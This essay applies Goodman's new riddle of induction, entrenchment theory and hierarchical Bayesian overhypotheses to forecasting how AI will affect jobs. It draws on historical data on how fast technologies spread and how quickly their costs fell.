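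In English, "technologies remain tools that people direct" has six words, and "the more capable direct the less capable" has seven. The extra word is surely no reason to change a forecast about AI. Sober went further and denied that simplicity is ever in itself a reason to believe something. When the simpler theory is more probable, he argued, some fact about the subject makes it so, and once we state that fact we don't need to mention simplicity.

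### Attempts to fix the language

If the results depend on the language, we need a reason to use one language rather than another. Carnap tried to supply one by requiring projectible properties to be purely qualitative. Even if we set aside Goodman's objection, this requirement is little help in choosing between the rivals in a dispute about AI. "Labour-saving technologies" and "machines for one kind of task" both pass, because neither names a date, place or individual. The requirement also excludes the useful generalization about lead paint.

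In 1990 the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors suggested a geometrical test, which uses a space with a dimension for each respect in which things can differ, such as hue or date. On his account, a natural property fills a convex region of this space, so anything between two things with the property has it too. Any colour between two greens is green, for example. Grue fails the test, because a green emerald first examined in 2030 and a blue one first examined in 2042 are both grue, but a turquoise emerald first examined in 2036, halfway between them, is not.

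Someone could still draw the space with a grue–bleen dimension in place of hue, and then "green" would be the property with a hole in the middle. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, tries to rule this out by asking what people can measure. He starts from a trick that defeats most definitions of simplicity, which is to let the symbol Ξ stand for everything a theory says and write the theory, however complicated, as Ξ = 0. He answers that nobody can measure Ξ directly.

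Scorzato holds that a single direct measurement gives a value with one unbroken margin of error. Nobody reads a thermometer as showing either 20 or 30 degrees but nothing in between. Suppose somebody examines an emerald very close to the moment t, with a slightly inaccurate clock. In ordinary terms, the result is a narrow range of greens and a narrow range of times. In the other vocabulary, the emerald is either grue or bleen, depending on which side of t the examination fell, and the margin of error splits into two separate patches. People who insist on measuring grue directly must accept less precise results or add further measurable quantities to their theory. Scorzato therefore defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest logically equivalent formulation that allows the same measurements with the same precision.

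This seems to separate "green" from "grue" by bringing in facts about clocks, colours and instruments. Scorzato accepts that the definition depends on what people can measure. He offers an account of how scientists choose between theories, and does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He would regard a demand for more as a return to Hume's problem. That may be fair to philosophers of science, but forecasters want to know what is likely to happen.

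Scorzato's account also helps less with gerrymandered classes of technologies than with emeralds. One of his examples is a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. To believe it, one must assume that people rarely lie, except for those who say they have lived in Bielefeld. A conspiracy theorist could hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everybody else. But to use that word throughout history and science, researchers would have to ask the subjects of every study whether they had ever lived in Bielefeld. They would have no such trouble with "technologies other than AI", since people can usually tell whether a product is AI. And Scorzato would discard the more complex of two equally accurate theories only if the difference in complexity is larger than the uncertainty in estimating it, so we would have to keep both rivals when they differ by a phrase.

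Another proposal, from 2025, examines what a generalization implies instead of the words in it. Suppose a birdwatcher predicts that she will see a black kite if and only if Senegal win a football match. She sees the kite and Senegal win, so she was right, but the prediction was arbitrary because her evidence about the bird is unrelated to her evidence about the match. "All emeralds are grue" has a similar implication, that there is a green emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before t. Looking at the stone establishes the first part and checking the date establishes the second, but neither establishes both. "All emeralds are green" implies that there is a grue emerald if and only if there is an emerald examined before t. Any evidence that an emerald is grue must already include evidence about the date, so this prediction is not arbitrary. Changing the vocabulary does not affect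 this result.

The test rules out "grue", but it lets through rivals that contradict each other. If the only evidence is a pink flamingo, "all geese are pink" and "all geese are grey" both pass. The test also depends on background knowledge. Suppose an inspector predicts that a house contains lead if and only if it was painted before 1978. The prediction is arbitrary if the inspector has never heard of the ban on lead paint. An inspector who knows about the ban can infer from the lead roughly when the house was painted, so the prediction is no longer arbitrary.

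### Changing one's mind as seldom as possible

Schulte (2001), in *Means-Ends Epistemology*, approached the riddle by asking what policy would suit somebody who wants to reach the truth eventually, without waiting longer than necessary, and with as few changes of mind as possible in the worst case. He did not try to say how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis.

Suppose we know that emeralds are either all green, or green up to some point and blue from then on, and that the switch could come at any point. Ann says "all green" unless a blue emerald turns up, in which case she changes her mind once and is right from then on. Ben starts by saying that the emeralds will turn blue at the tenth. If the tenth is green, he must at some stage switch to "all green", or he would never reach the truth if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald may then appear, and he has to change his mind a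 second time. Schulte, with Kevin Kelly, proved that Ann's policy is the only one that is sure to reach the truth, does not delay, and never needs more than one change of mind.

This argument comes closest of the formal arguments to solving Goodman's problem. It favors no hypothesis in advance, and it does not depend on vocabulary, because translating a hypothesis does not change which observations would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) points out that people who spoke of grue and bleen would reach the same recommendation. However, the argument does depend on which possibilities are being considered.

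If the list has only two entries, "all green" and "grue" with one fixed date, green loses its advantage. The emerald examined at that date may refute whichever one a person adopts, so the worst case is one change of mind either way. The only way to be sure of avoiding a change is to wait until the date has passed. People who have to plan for AI cannot wait, and a dispute over whether one particular technology will break a pattern looks more like this short list than like the endless one.

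A longer list of hypotheses can favour grue, as David Chart showed in a reply published in 2000. He used hypotheses on which emeralds are green up to some point, blue for a while, and then green for good. In a simple example of this sort, there is a single date at which emeralds may turn blue, after which they may stay blue or turn green again at any later point. Ann starts with "all green", and in the worst case she has to change her mind twice, once when the emeralds turn blue and again when they turn back. Someone who starts with "grue" needs at most one change. If the emerald at the critical date is green, he switches to "all green" and never has to change again. If it is blue, he keeps "grue" unless green returns. The policy with the fewest changes in the worst case is therefore to predict blue after seeing only green emeralds.

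In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepted Chart's construction as "rigorous and correct". But he replied that his theory is about choosing from a given list of hypotheses, and that deciding which hypotheses belong on the list is a separate problem.

The separate problem accounts for most of the difficulty in forecasting work. Suppose the list contains three hypotheses: that new jobs will follow AI as they followed earlier machines, that AI will end this pattern permanently, and that AI will end it for some years before jobs return. The structure is the same as in the example above, so the policy with the fewest changes is to predict now that AI will end the pattern permanently. Without the third hypothesis there would be no reason to prefer that forecast, yet it would be very odd to become more pessimistic because someone had mentioned that jobs might come back.

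### What every formal rule leaves out

Michael Titelbaum's *Not Enough There There* (2010) proves a general result about language dependence. For example, if we swap the words "green" and "blue" in every statement about emeralds first examined after t, the reports of past observations stay the same, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" change places. A rule that judges evidence only by logical form, and treats no property as special, must give the same verdict before and after the swap, so it cannot favour either hypothesis. Titelbaum showed that the same difficulty arises beyond colours and dates. Anyone who thinks that evidence favours one such hypothesis over another must treat some properties as special and explain how we know which ones they are, or else accept that the answer depends partly on the person judging.

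One may object that the exchange is never this clean. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, points out that Goodman's argument needs a perfect symmetry between the two pairs of colour words. Real emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium absorb some wavelengths of light and let others through. If emeralds turned blue and the rest of physics stayed the same, the chromium or the light would be behaving abnormally. Restoring the symmetry would require matching changes everywhere, and at some point the two sides might only be describing the same world in different words. Scorzato makes a similar point about a world in which every green thing turned blue and every blue thing green.

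The objection seems right, and it explains why nobody worries about emeralds in practice. But it uses chemistry to choose between the rivals, and a formal rule was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge. Nobody has an equally well-tested account of why people found new work after the harvester was introduced.

Formal rules can still keep people from arguing about the wrong thing. Suppose two forecasters accept the same history, but one gives a 90 per cent chance that plenty of new jobs will follow AI and the other gives 20 per cent. If both of their generalizations made the history equally probable, then by Bayes's rule their odds differed just as much before they looked at it. They need not argue about whether the history should include the spreadsheet, and can instead ask each other what their starting odds were based on. One may say that employers will hire people for new kinds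 of work only where a machine cannot do it more cheaply. The other may say that customers will pay extra for a human teacher or nurse. The forecasters can look for evidence about both claims.

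## Goodman's test: how the terms have been used before

In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman turned to the predictions people had already made instead of offering a better formal rule. People have used "green" for centuries to predict what things will look like, but nobody has seriously used "grue" to predict anything. Goodman thought this difference was enough to choose between the two terms.

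### What counts as a projection

In Goodman's sense, people project a generalization when they adopt it after checking some of its cases and before checking the rest. At that time it must be supported (it has at least one confirmed instance), unviolated (it has no known counterexample) and unexhausted (some of its cases are still unchecked). Somebody must actually have adopted it. Every jeweller who predicted that the next emerald would be green had evidence that fitted "grue" equally well, but none of them predicted that it would be grue, so their predictions don't count as projections of "grue".

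A term's entrenchment is its record of such projections, not its familiarity. Everybody knows the phrase "third son" from fairy tales, but hardly anybody has checked a few third sons and drawn a conclusion about the others. A new phrase can be well entrenched from its first day. Dorst (2014) emphasizes in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that Goodman credited the record to the class of things and not to the word. When physicists began to call gold the element with 79 protons, the new phrase picked out the same things as "gold", so it inherited the record of every prediction about gold.

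Films have helped make "artificial intelligence" a familiar term, but they don't add to its entrenchment. Engineers' predictions do, for example when engineers see that larger language models make fewer mistakes and expect the next one to make fewer still. Polemic Paine's post about farmers and navvies also adds a little to the entrenchment of the class of machines it relies on, even if Paine turns out to be wrong, because Goodman counted projections whether or not they succeeded.

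### When one generalization overrides another

Two generalizations conflict when they make incompatible predictions about at least one case. "All emeralds are green" conflicts with "all emeralds are grue" as long as some emeralds stay unexamined until t. "All emeralds are green" does not conflict with "all emeralds are hard", so we can accept both, however much the past use of "green" and "hard" differs.

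Goodman compared only generalizations that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. If two of these conflict, the much better entrenched one overrides the other. A generalization is better entrenched if either its class term or its property term has a clearly longer record than the other generalization's, and its remaining term has at least as good a record. The two claims about emeralds have the same class term, and "green" has a far longer record than "grue", so the claim about green overrides the claim about grue. Goodman added that a generalization cannot override anything while it conflicts with a still better entrenched one. Otherwise a bad generalization could eliminate an unusual but harmless one before being overridden itself.

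The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives the three possible verdicts:

- Projectible: the generalization is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and all those that conflict with it are overridden.
- Unprojectible: it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden.
- Nonprojectible: it conflicts with another generalization, both are supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and neither is overridden.

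The last two names are easy to confuse. An unprojectible generalization is ruled out, while a nonprojectible one conflicts with a rival and neither is ruled out. Suppose a walker has found, without exception, that red mushrooms are poisonous and that mushrooms growing on birch stumps are edible. Then she finds a red mushroom on a birch stump. "Red" and "birch" both have long records of use, so both generalizations are nonprojectible under the rule. She needs more evidence to choose between them, and should not eat the mushroom until she has it.

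### Terms with little record of their own

A new term for a new class of things has no record of past predictions. Goodman let it inherit some entrenchment from what he called a parent term, a term that applies to the class as a whole. For instance, "army division" applies to the 26th Division, so it is a parent of "soldier in the 26th Division". People have made many predictions about army divisions, so a term for the soldiers of a newly formed one starts with some entrenchment.

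"AI system" could acquire entrenchment in the same way. One of its parents is "kind of machine", which applies to the class of looms, the class of tractors and the class of AI systems. People have long made predictions about kinds of machine, such as that a new kind will be unreliable at first and become cheaper as factories make more of it. So even in its first years, "AI system" was a better term to project than "thing that is an AI system if released on a Tuesday and otherwise a bicycle", which has no parent with a comparable record.

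Inherited entrenchment counts for less than the entrenchment a term has earned through its own past use. Goodman used it to compare two terms only when neither had earned much more than the other. It also doesn't directly settle how AI will affect jobs. Strong inherited entrenchment makes "AI system" an acceptable term for predictions, but people on both sides of the debate about AI and jobs can use the term in their predictions.

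### Two generalizations about AI

Suppose AI becomes what Tao Lin expects, able to do nearly everything that human specialists do. It will then belong to two classes at once, like the red mushroom on the birch stump, and each class has its own generalization:

- Labour-saving machines leave new kinds of work to people.
- Systems that can do most cognitive work take up new kinds of work.

Looms, tractors and spreadsheets support the claim that machines leave new work to people. The evidence for the other claim, that systems able to do most cognitive work take up new work, comes from people, who have been the only such systems. For example, farmhands' children became typists, and typists' children became programmers. The claims conflict over AI, because the first implies that people will do the new work and the second implies that AI will. Both claims have exceptions, so it is better to read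 them as claims about what mostly happens, although Goodman wrote his rule for claims about all cases.

Applied strictly, the rule favours the claim about machines. People have made predictions about labour-saving machines for two centuries, but hardly anybody made predictions about "systems that can do most cognitive work" before AI. The newer phrase cannot take over the record of "people" in the way that the phrase about protons took over the record of "gold". If AI belongs to the class of such systems but not to the class of people, the two classes differ, even though they had the same members until recently. The claim about machines therefore overrides its rival, which becomes unprojectible.

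A pessimist can answer Paine by restating the worry in older terms, as the generalization that cheaper substitutes take over the work they can do. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, and lorries replaced horses. Merchants have made predictions about cheaper substitutes for at least as long as anyone has made them about labour-saving machines. If AI can do the new kinds of work for less than people charge, this generalization implies that AI will do that work. Neither side's terms have a much better record of use in past predictions, so neither generalization overrides the other, and both are nonprojectible.

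Goodman's rule works when the difference in entrenchment is large, such as between an ordinary word and one a philosopher made up. But people who argue about AI mostly use ordinary words, and a side that starts with an unusual phrase can usually find a common one that serves nearly as well. The difference is therefore likely to be too small, in many cases, for the rule to settle the argument.

The rule rejects the hypothesis "every technology except AI remains a tool that people direct, and AI does not". Nobody has a history of projecting the property "remains a tool unless it is AI", so the simpler hypothesis that every technology remains a tool overrides this one. Someone who expects AI to escape human direction needs a rival hypothesis whose terms have a history of being projected.

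Forecasters can also use a tie to decide what evidence to look for. New kinds of work, such as checking what AI agents have done, have appeared since companies began using language models. If companies keep hiring people for this work when AI could do it as well for less, that will count against the claim about cheaper substitutes. If they give most of it to AI, that will count against the claim about labour-saving machines.

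### Kahane's criticism

Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that Goodman had not solved his own riddle. He offered two kinds of counterexample, one against the theory as a whole and one against particular essential parts of it. In a later exchange he doubted that anyone could make the notion of conflict clear.

The doubt about conflict matters for AI. The hypotheses "people who lose work to machines find other work" and "people who lose work to machines move into work that machines cannot yet do" conflict only if machines become able to do nearly all work. So to decide whether the rule applies to this pair, we must already have a view on how capable AI will become, which is much of what the argument was about.

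The rule can also let through too many generalizations. If the first three men checked in a room are third sons, it is hard to think of a well-entrenched rival that would override "all the men in this room are third sons". Yet Goodman himself used this as an example of a generalization that its instances do not confirm. He dealt with such cases at a second stage, using overhypotheses (generalizations about generalizations) to adjust how projectible the surviving generalizations were.

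### Is entrenchment only luck?

Goodman held that "green" became the right word to project because we were in the habit of projecting it. In his words, "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". Ansgar Seide, in a chapter of Ernst, Steinbrenner and Scholz's *From Logic to Art* (2009), points out that this reverses the usual order, since most people would say we got into the habit because the word was right. A critic would say Goodman's view makes good induction an accident, because if our ancestors had happened to use "grue", we would now expect blue emeralds and consider that sound reasoning.

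Goodman accepted much of this, describing our vocabulary as the product of "chance choices sanctified by habit". W. V. Quine hoped to reduce the role of luck by appealing to evolution, which might have shaped our sense of similarity to fit the kinds of thing that matter in nature. Goodman replied that creatures who sorted things by "grue" would have done exactly as well so far as creatures who sorted them by "green", because the two words sort things the same way until t, so natural selection could not have favored either.

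That reply is correct about switch dates still to come, but many possible switch dates have passed. People who used a version of "grue" that switched from green to blue in 1900 would have expected blue emeralds in 1901 and been wrong. Similarly, in 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that automation would leave less and less for people to do, but the number of Americans with jobs has more than doubled since. This record is some reason to distrust people who announce a break in the pattern, though a weaker one when they can point to something that was missing in 1964, as Lin can.

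Another objection is that the theory begs the question, since trusting a term because people relied on it before is itself an induction. To show this, Dorst calls a generalization "protoprojectible" if it is projectible before some future date or unprojectible after it. Experience so far fits "entrenched generalizations are projectible" and "entrenched generalizations are protoprojectible" equally well. Anyone who prefers the first because "projectible" is the more established word is using the rule to support itself. Dorst does not think this defeats Goodman's theory, since Goodman was not looking for that kind of justification.

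Goodman also argued that rival tests tacitly depend on entrenchment. In 1960 Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein suggested that one picture can represent green things at any date, whereas a painter would need green paint for grue things before t and blue paint for those after. Goodman answered that black and white cross-hatching could stand for "grue" in a single picture. This could seem like cheating only because painters do not customarily represent colours that way, and Goodman's own test also relies on custom.

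Dorst's main objection is that this style of argument also undermines Goodman's test. We can measure the entrenchment of a class only if we know which class people meant by a word. Everything our grandparents called green was also grue, so we cannot tell from their usage that they meant the green things. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to know than facts about which classes matter in nature.

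This is a practical difficulty with machines, though it seems far-fetched with emeralds, since nobody doubts what our grandparents meant. Victorian economists who made predictions about labour-saving machinery could have meant any device that saves labour, or only devices that each take over one kind of task. Nearly every machine they knew fit both descriptions, so they had no need to decide. Unless they meant the wider class, their predictions do not help to entrench a term that covers AI.

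### New terms and new cases

Goodman's rule favours old words, but he did not want it to exclude new terms such as "radioactive". It lets people project a new term until it conflicts with a better entrenched one. Even then the new term can win if the older generalization meets a counterexample. For a long time chemists had good reason to hold that no element turns into another. Around 1901 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that thorium was doing so, which refuted the generalization despite its long use.

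Chemists could wait for thorium to provide a counterexample. A government that must decide now whether to prepare for mass unemployment would like to know in advance whether the older generalization will fail, but the rule will favour that generalization until a counterexample appears.

Some useful properties may never have had a name. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) discussed evidence that neural networks classify images partly by features that people cannot perceive. In a 2019 experiment, networks trained only on images altered to fool other networks classified ordinary images well. When the researchers removed such features from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate. Buckner left open whether these features are real properties of things or artifacts of the method, like lens flare in a photograph. Either way,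 they helped predict labels, even though people had no entrenched terms for them.

The test is weakest when an established term meets a case unlike any that people used it to predict. Take the rule that speeds add. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train doing 100 moves over the ground at 105. According to the formula Einstein published in 1905, the combined speed is

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

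where u and v are the two speeds and c is the speed of light. For the passenger, this differs from 105 by less than one part in a thousand trillion. In 1850, walkers on trains would have supported both formulas, and simple addition had a far longer record. Goodman's rule would have struck out Einstein's formula, and physicists would have had no reason to complain. But people had earned that record entirely at low speeds, and for two particles that each travel at nine tenths of the speed of light, simple addition is wrong by almost a factor of two.

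A term's entrenchment depends on how often people have projected it, not on the range of cases they projected it over. Until recently, people projected "labour-saving machine" only over machines that left most thinking to people. Another thousand predictions about looms would entrench the term further but wouldn't show how far beyond looms it can be trusted.

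## How much past technologies have resembled one another

A forecaster also needs to know how much the things a term covers have in common, which the term's entrenchment does not show. If every past technology took about thirty years to spread, thirty years is a sensible guess for the next one, but the record is a much poorer guide if some took two years and others took a century. Goodman brought in facts of this kind at the second stage of his theory.

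### Bags of marbles

Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several and finds that each holds marbles of only one colour, though the colour differs from bag to bag. She then takes one red marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but here it is a good reason to expect the rest to be red.

The other bags give a reason to project the claim that all the marbles in the new bag are red, even if none of those bags held a red marble. They support the generalization that every bag in this stack holds marbles of one colour. Goodman called this generalization an overhypothesis of the narrower claim about the new bag. Each term in the overhypothesis is a parent of a term in the narrower claim, as "army division" is a parent of "soldier in the 26th Division". "Bag in the stack" applies to the contents of the new bag taken as a whole,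 and "of one colour" applies to the class of red things.

Overhypotheses partly answer Mill's question of why one instance is sometimes enough to support a generalization. A chemist can generalize from one sample of a new substance because samples of any other pure substance have had the same melting point and density. Birds of a single species often differ in colour, so even a long run of black crows is weaker evidence that all crows are black. Finding that one person in a room is a third son is no reason to expect that others there are too, because people in other rooms have not shared a birth order.

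According to Goodman, how much an overhypothesis helps depends on how projectible it is, how much support it has and how specific it is. Two hundred uniform bags give it more support than two do. When overhypotheses conflict, the more specific one counts for more, so if the bags in this stack turn out to be mixed, it hardly matters that most bags of marbles elsewhere are uniform.

To show why projectibility matters, Goodman made up the word "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to one particular bag of marbles. Suppose that every fleet anyone has inspected consisted of ships of one colour. This gives plenty of support to the overhypothesis "every bagleet is uniform in colour", which also covers the bag. But the ships' uniformity is no reason to expect the marbles to be all one colour. Goodman's explanation was that "bagleet" has no history of use in predictions, so an overhypothesis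 about bagleets adds almost no projectibility to a hypothesis about the marbles. Someone who thinks we can learn nothing about AI from looms is in effect treating "technology" like "bagleet", even though people have made many predictions about technologies.

### Learning how mixed the bags are

Goodman's three factors do not yield a number. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned his example into a calculation. Their model is hierarchical because it has several levels, each of which supplies the prior for the level below:

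- At the bottom is the mix of colours in each bag.
- Above that are two numbers that describe the stack. One is β, the share of black marbles across all the bags. The other is α, which is close to zero if each bag is nearly uniform and large if each bag has much the same mix as the whole stack.
- At the top is a prior for α and β, which the researchers fixed in advance.

Suppose the marbles are all black or white and somebody draws one black marble from a new bag. For given values of α and β, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

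(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

This is essentially Carnap's formula for a single observation, except that people can estimate α, which corresponds to his λ, from the other bags.

If α is 1 and β is one half, their averages under the researchers' prior, then drawing one black marble from a new bag makes the expected share of black marbles in that bag 0.75. If twenty marbles had already been drawn from each of twenty other bags, and ten bags had given only white marbles and ten only black, the expected share would be 0.99. This corresponds to an α of about 0.02, at which one marble is almost as informative as twenty from the same bag.

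If the earlier bags were mixed, we learn much less from one marble. Suppose they fell into four equal groups, with 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent black marbles in each bag of the respective groups. That spread corresponds to an α of about 14. Drawing one black marble from the new bag then raises its expected share of black marbles from 25 per cent to only 30 per cent.

People seem to generalise more readily from a single case when they expect members of a group to share the trait in question. In a 1983 experiment, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine landing on an island and meeting one member of an unknown tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Most people concluded that nearly the whole tribe was brown-skinned, but gave a much lower figure for obesity. They often explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

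Children can learn an overhypothesis from very few examples. In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues reported teaching 17-month-old children four invented nouns, using two objects for each. The two objects had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. After eight weeks, the researchers showed the children an object of a new kind and asked them to pick which of three others was the same kind. They picked the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given about 33 per cent. Children of that age do not usually favour shape in this way.

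Kemp and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a fixed number of observations. To learn whether bags in general are uniform, someone who can draw 64 marbles should draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals a great deal about those two bags but little about the others. Drawing one from each of 64 bags reveals nothing about uniformity, because it takes at least two marbles from the same bag to see whether they match. Likewise, knowing everything about the railway and the telephone would teach a historian little about other technologies.

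### A forecast with invented numbers

The same reasoning works for quantities, such as how many years a technology takes to reach some level of use. Suppose that past technologies took 30 years on average, that the first few years of data on a new one point to 10 years, and that forecasts from such early data typically miss by about 6 years (the standard deviation of their errors). How long should we expect the new technology to take?

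It depends on T, the standard deviation between technologies, which is a measure of how far they typically were from their average of 30. The weight to put on the new technology's own data is

T² / (T² + 6²)

and the rest of the weight goes on the past average. In the table, the last column supposes there is an even chance that the new technology does not come from this stack at all, in which case only its own data count and the forecast is 10 years.

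| Spread between past technologies (T) | Weight on the new data | Forecast if the technology comes from the stack | Average forecast at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.1 | 28 years | 19 years |
| 6 years | 0.5 | 20 years | 15 years |
| 12 years | 0.8 | 14 years | 12 years |

If past technologies all took close to 30 years, early data suggesting 10 years for AI are probably misleading, and we should expect 28. If past technologies averaged 30 years but varied widely, 10 years would not be unusual, so we should mostly believe the early data. Two people who agree on the average and the early data can therefore still make forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

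Doubt about the stack makes the most difference when past technologies were very similar. With a spread of 2 years, it lowers the forecast from 28 years to 19. But someone with these beliefs should expect a result near 28 or near 10 rather than near 19, so a plan made for 19 may not suit either outcome.

The odds that a technology belongs to the stack should also reflect the early data. If the errors are normally distributed, a technology from the stack would give an early reading of 10 or lower about once in 1,300 times with a spread of 2 years, and about once in 15 with a spread of 12 years. So a forecaster who gives even odds after seeing a reading of 10 must have been fairly confident beforehand that the technology belonged, at least when the spread is small.

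### How long technologies took to spread

The real spread between technologies is much larger than 12 years. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 47 years (45 in the version they published under the same title in 2010), with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variance, and differences between countries for 18 per cent. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the spread between technologies was about 39 × √0.54, or 29 years.

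*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, electric cars, and wind and solar power. The average lag was 41 years. Averages for individual technologies ranged from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships, and the standard deviation of these averages was again about 29 years. Only 57 per cent of the estimates for individual technologies in individual countries were plausible and precise enough to use, which makes these figures less reliable than they look.

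If T is 29 in the invented example, the new technology's own data get 96 per cent of the weight and the forecast is just under 11 years. The 30-year average for past technologies then has almost no effect on the forecast.

History is more useful for guessing how a technology will spread from one country to the next. In Fink and colleagues' data, differences between technologies account for 58 per cent of the variance in adoption lags, so lags for the same technology are moderately similar across countries. Suppose a new technology reached one randomly chosen country after 10 years. A reasonable guess for another country would be about 23 years, which is a little closer to 10 than to the overall average of 41. In practice, early data come from the countries that adopt first, which are not a random sample.

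Some of the variation between technologies follows a trend. Fink and colleagues found that lags shrink by about 1.1 per cent for each later year of invention. Their fitted line gives a lag of 77 years for a technology invented in 1820, about 26 for 1920 and about 8 for 2020. Another line, which they fitted to technologies invented after 1990, gives less than 2 years for 2020.

The same study can therefore support a forecast of 41 years, 8 years, or under 2 years. Each comes from a true description of the record, just as "green" and "grue" both truly described the emeralds. The longest forecast projects a fixed average, the middle one projects a steady decline, and the shortest projects a decline seen in only three technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks. The decline may also be partly an artefact. 4G dates from 2009 and the data on it end in 2023, so they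 could not have contained a lag of 40 years even if some countries will eventually have one.

### How little early data can show

The error for the early data was probably larger than 6 years, because many different adoption curves start out nearly the same. The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off.

In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) tested several methods by giving them data only up to 2015 and comparing their projections for 2023 with what happened.

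| Method | Onshore wind, share of world electricity | Solar, share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve, which never levels off | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve, which levels off | 5% | 1.5% |
| Jakhmola and colleagues' model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual figure for 2023 | 7% | 5.3% |

Forecasts of this kind usually use exponential or logistic curves, but the two curves' projections for solar power differed by a factor of eight after only eight years. Jakhmola and colleagues made better forecasts by using the countries that adopted wind and solar power early as a guide to the others. They also left out each country's erratic first years, which they found uninformative about later growth. Their test slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because for each technology they kept the version that had performed best. But it is good evidence that pooling similar cases can improve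 forecasts, at least when the cases are countries adopting the same technology.

The history of other technologies matters more when early data on the new one are poor. If the new data in the invented example have an error of 30 years, and T, the spread between past technologies, is still 29 years, the new data get a weight of 0.48 and the forecast is about 20 years. A wide spread is therefore not enough reason to ignore past technologies. We also need to know how good the new technology's own data are, and for a very new technology they are often poor.

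People who forecast the sales of new products have the same difficulty. Many use the Bass model, in which some customers buy a product on their own initiative and others imitate them. According to *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), every method of estimating the model's parameters is unreliable when there are few observations. Before a launch, some forecasters take the parameters from similar existing products, so they have to decide which products are similar before they have any sales to compare.

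### How fast costs fell

Costs are easier to compare than adoption, because many industries have recorded them every year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested six proposed laws by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data up to some past date and checking it against later data.

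Wright's law gave the best forecasts. It comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplanes and states that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Moore's law, which in its general form states that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. A more complicated law that combined the two matched past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

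Errors grew with the length of the forecast. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose by about 0.025 for each additional year. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Wright's and Moore's laws are a real example of rival rules that fit the same cases. Production of almost all the 62 technologies grew at a roughly steady rate, and the two laws make the same predictions when growth is steady. Suppose that production doubles every three years and costs fall by 26 per cent over the same time. Wright's law ties the fall to the doubling, while Moore's ties it to the passage of three years. If companies then began to double production every year, Wright's law would predict a fall of 26 per cent a year, but Moore's would still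 predict about 10 per cent. The database held too few cases of this kind to tell the laws apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws' forecasts nearly always erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law affects spending decisions, unlike most philosophers' examples of rival hypotheses. A government that subsidizes a technology to make it cheaper is relying on something like Wright's law. If Moore's law is right, costs would fall over time without the subsidy, so the government could wait.

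In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, leaving out 13 that included nuclear power and crude oil. Even among the 53, costs fell at very different rates: about 2 per cent a year for electric cookers, 10 per cent for solar panels, 39 per cent for transistors and 57 per cent for DNA sequencing. A forecast for DNA sequencing based on the average of the others would have greatly underestimated how fast its cost fell.

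They therefore estimated each technology's rate of improvement from its own history, and also how irregular its progress had been. But they assumed that the same kind of random process lay behind all of them. In this process, the cost changes each year by the technology's usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In its simplest version, a forecast that looks τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, has an average squared error that grows in proportion to

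τ + τ²/m

The first part comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. For a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the two parts are 20 and 80, so most of the error comes from misjudging the trend. With 33 yearly changes, the number available for solar panels, the second part falls to about 12.

Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasting model with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicted, because a good or bad year tended to affect the next. Once they allowed for this, the errors for all the technologies fitted a single distribution quite well. Individual series were too short to show how strongly one year affects the next, so they used one figure for all of them. In their forecast for solar panels, they used only this figure from other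 technologies and estimated the rate of improvement from solar panels alone. The forecast gave about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

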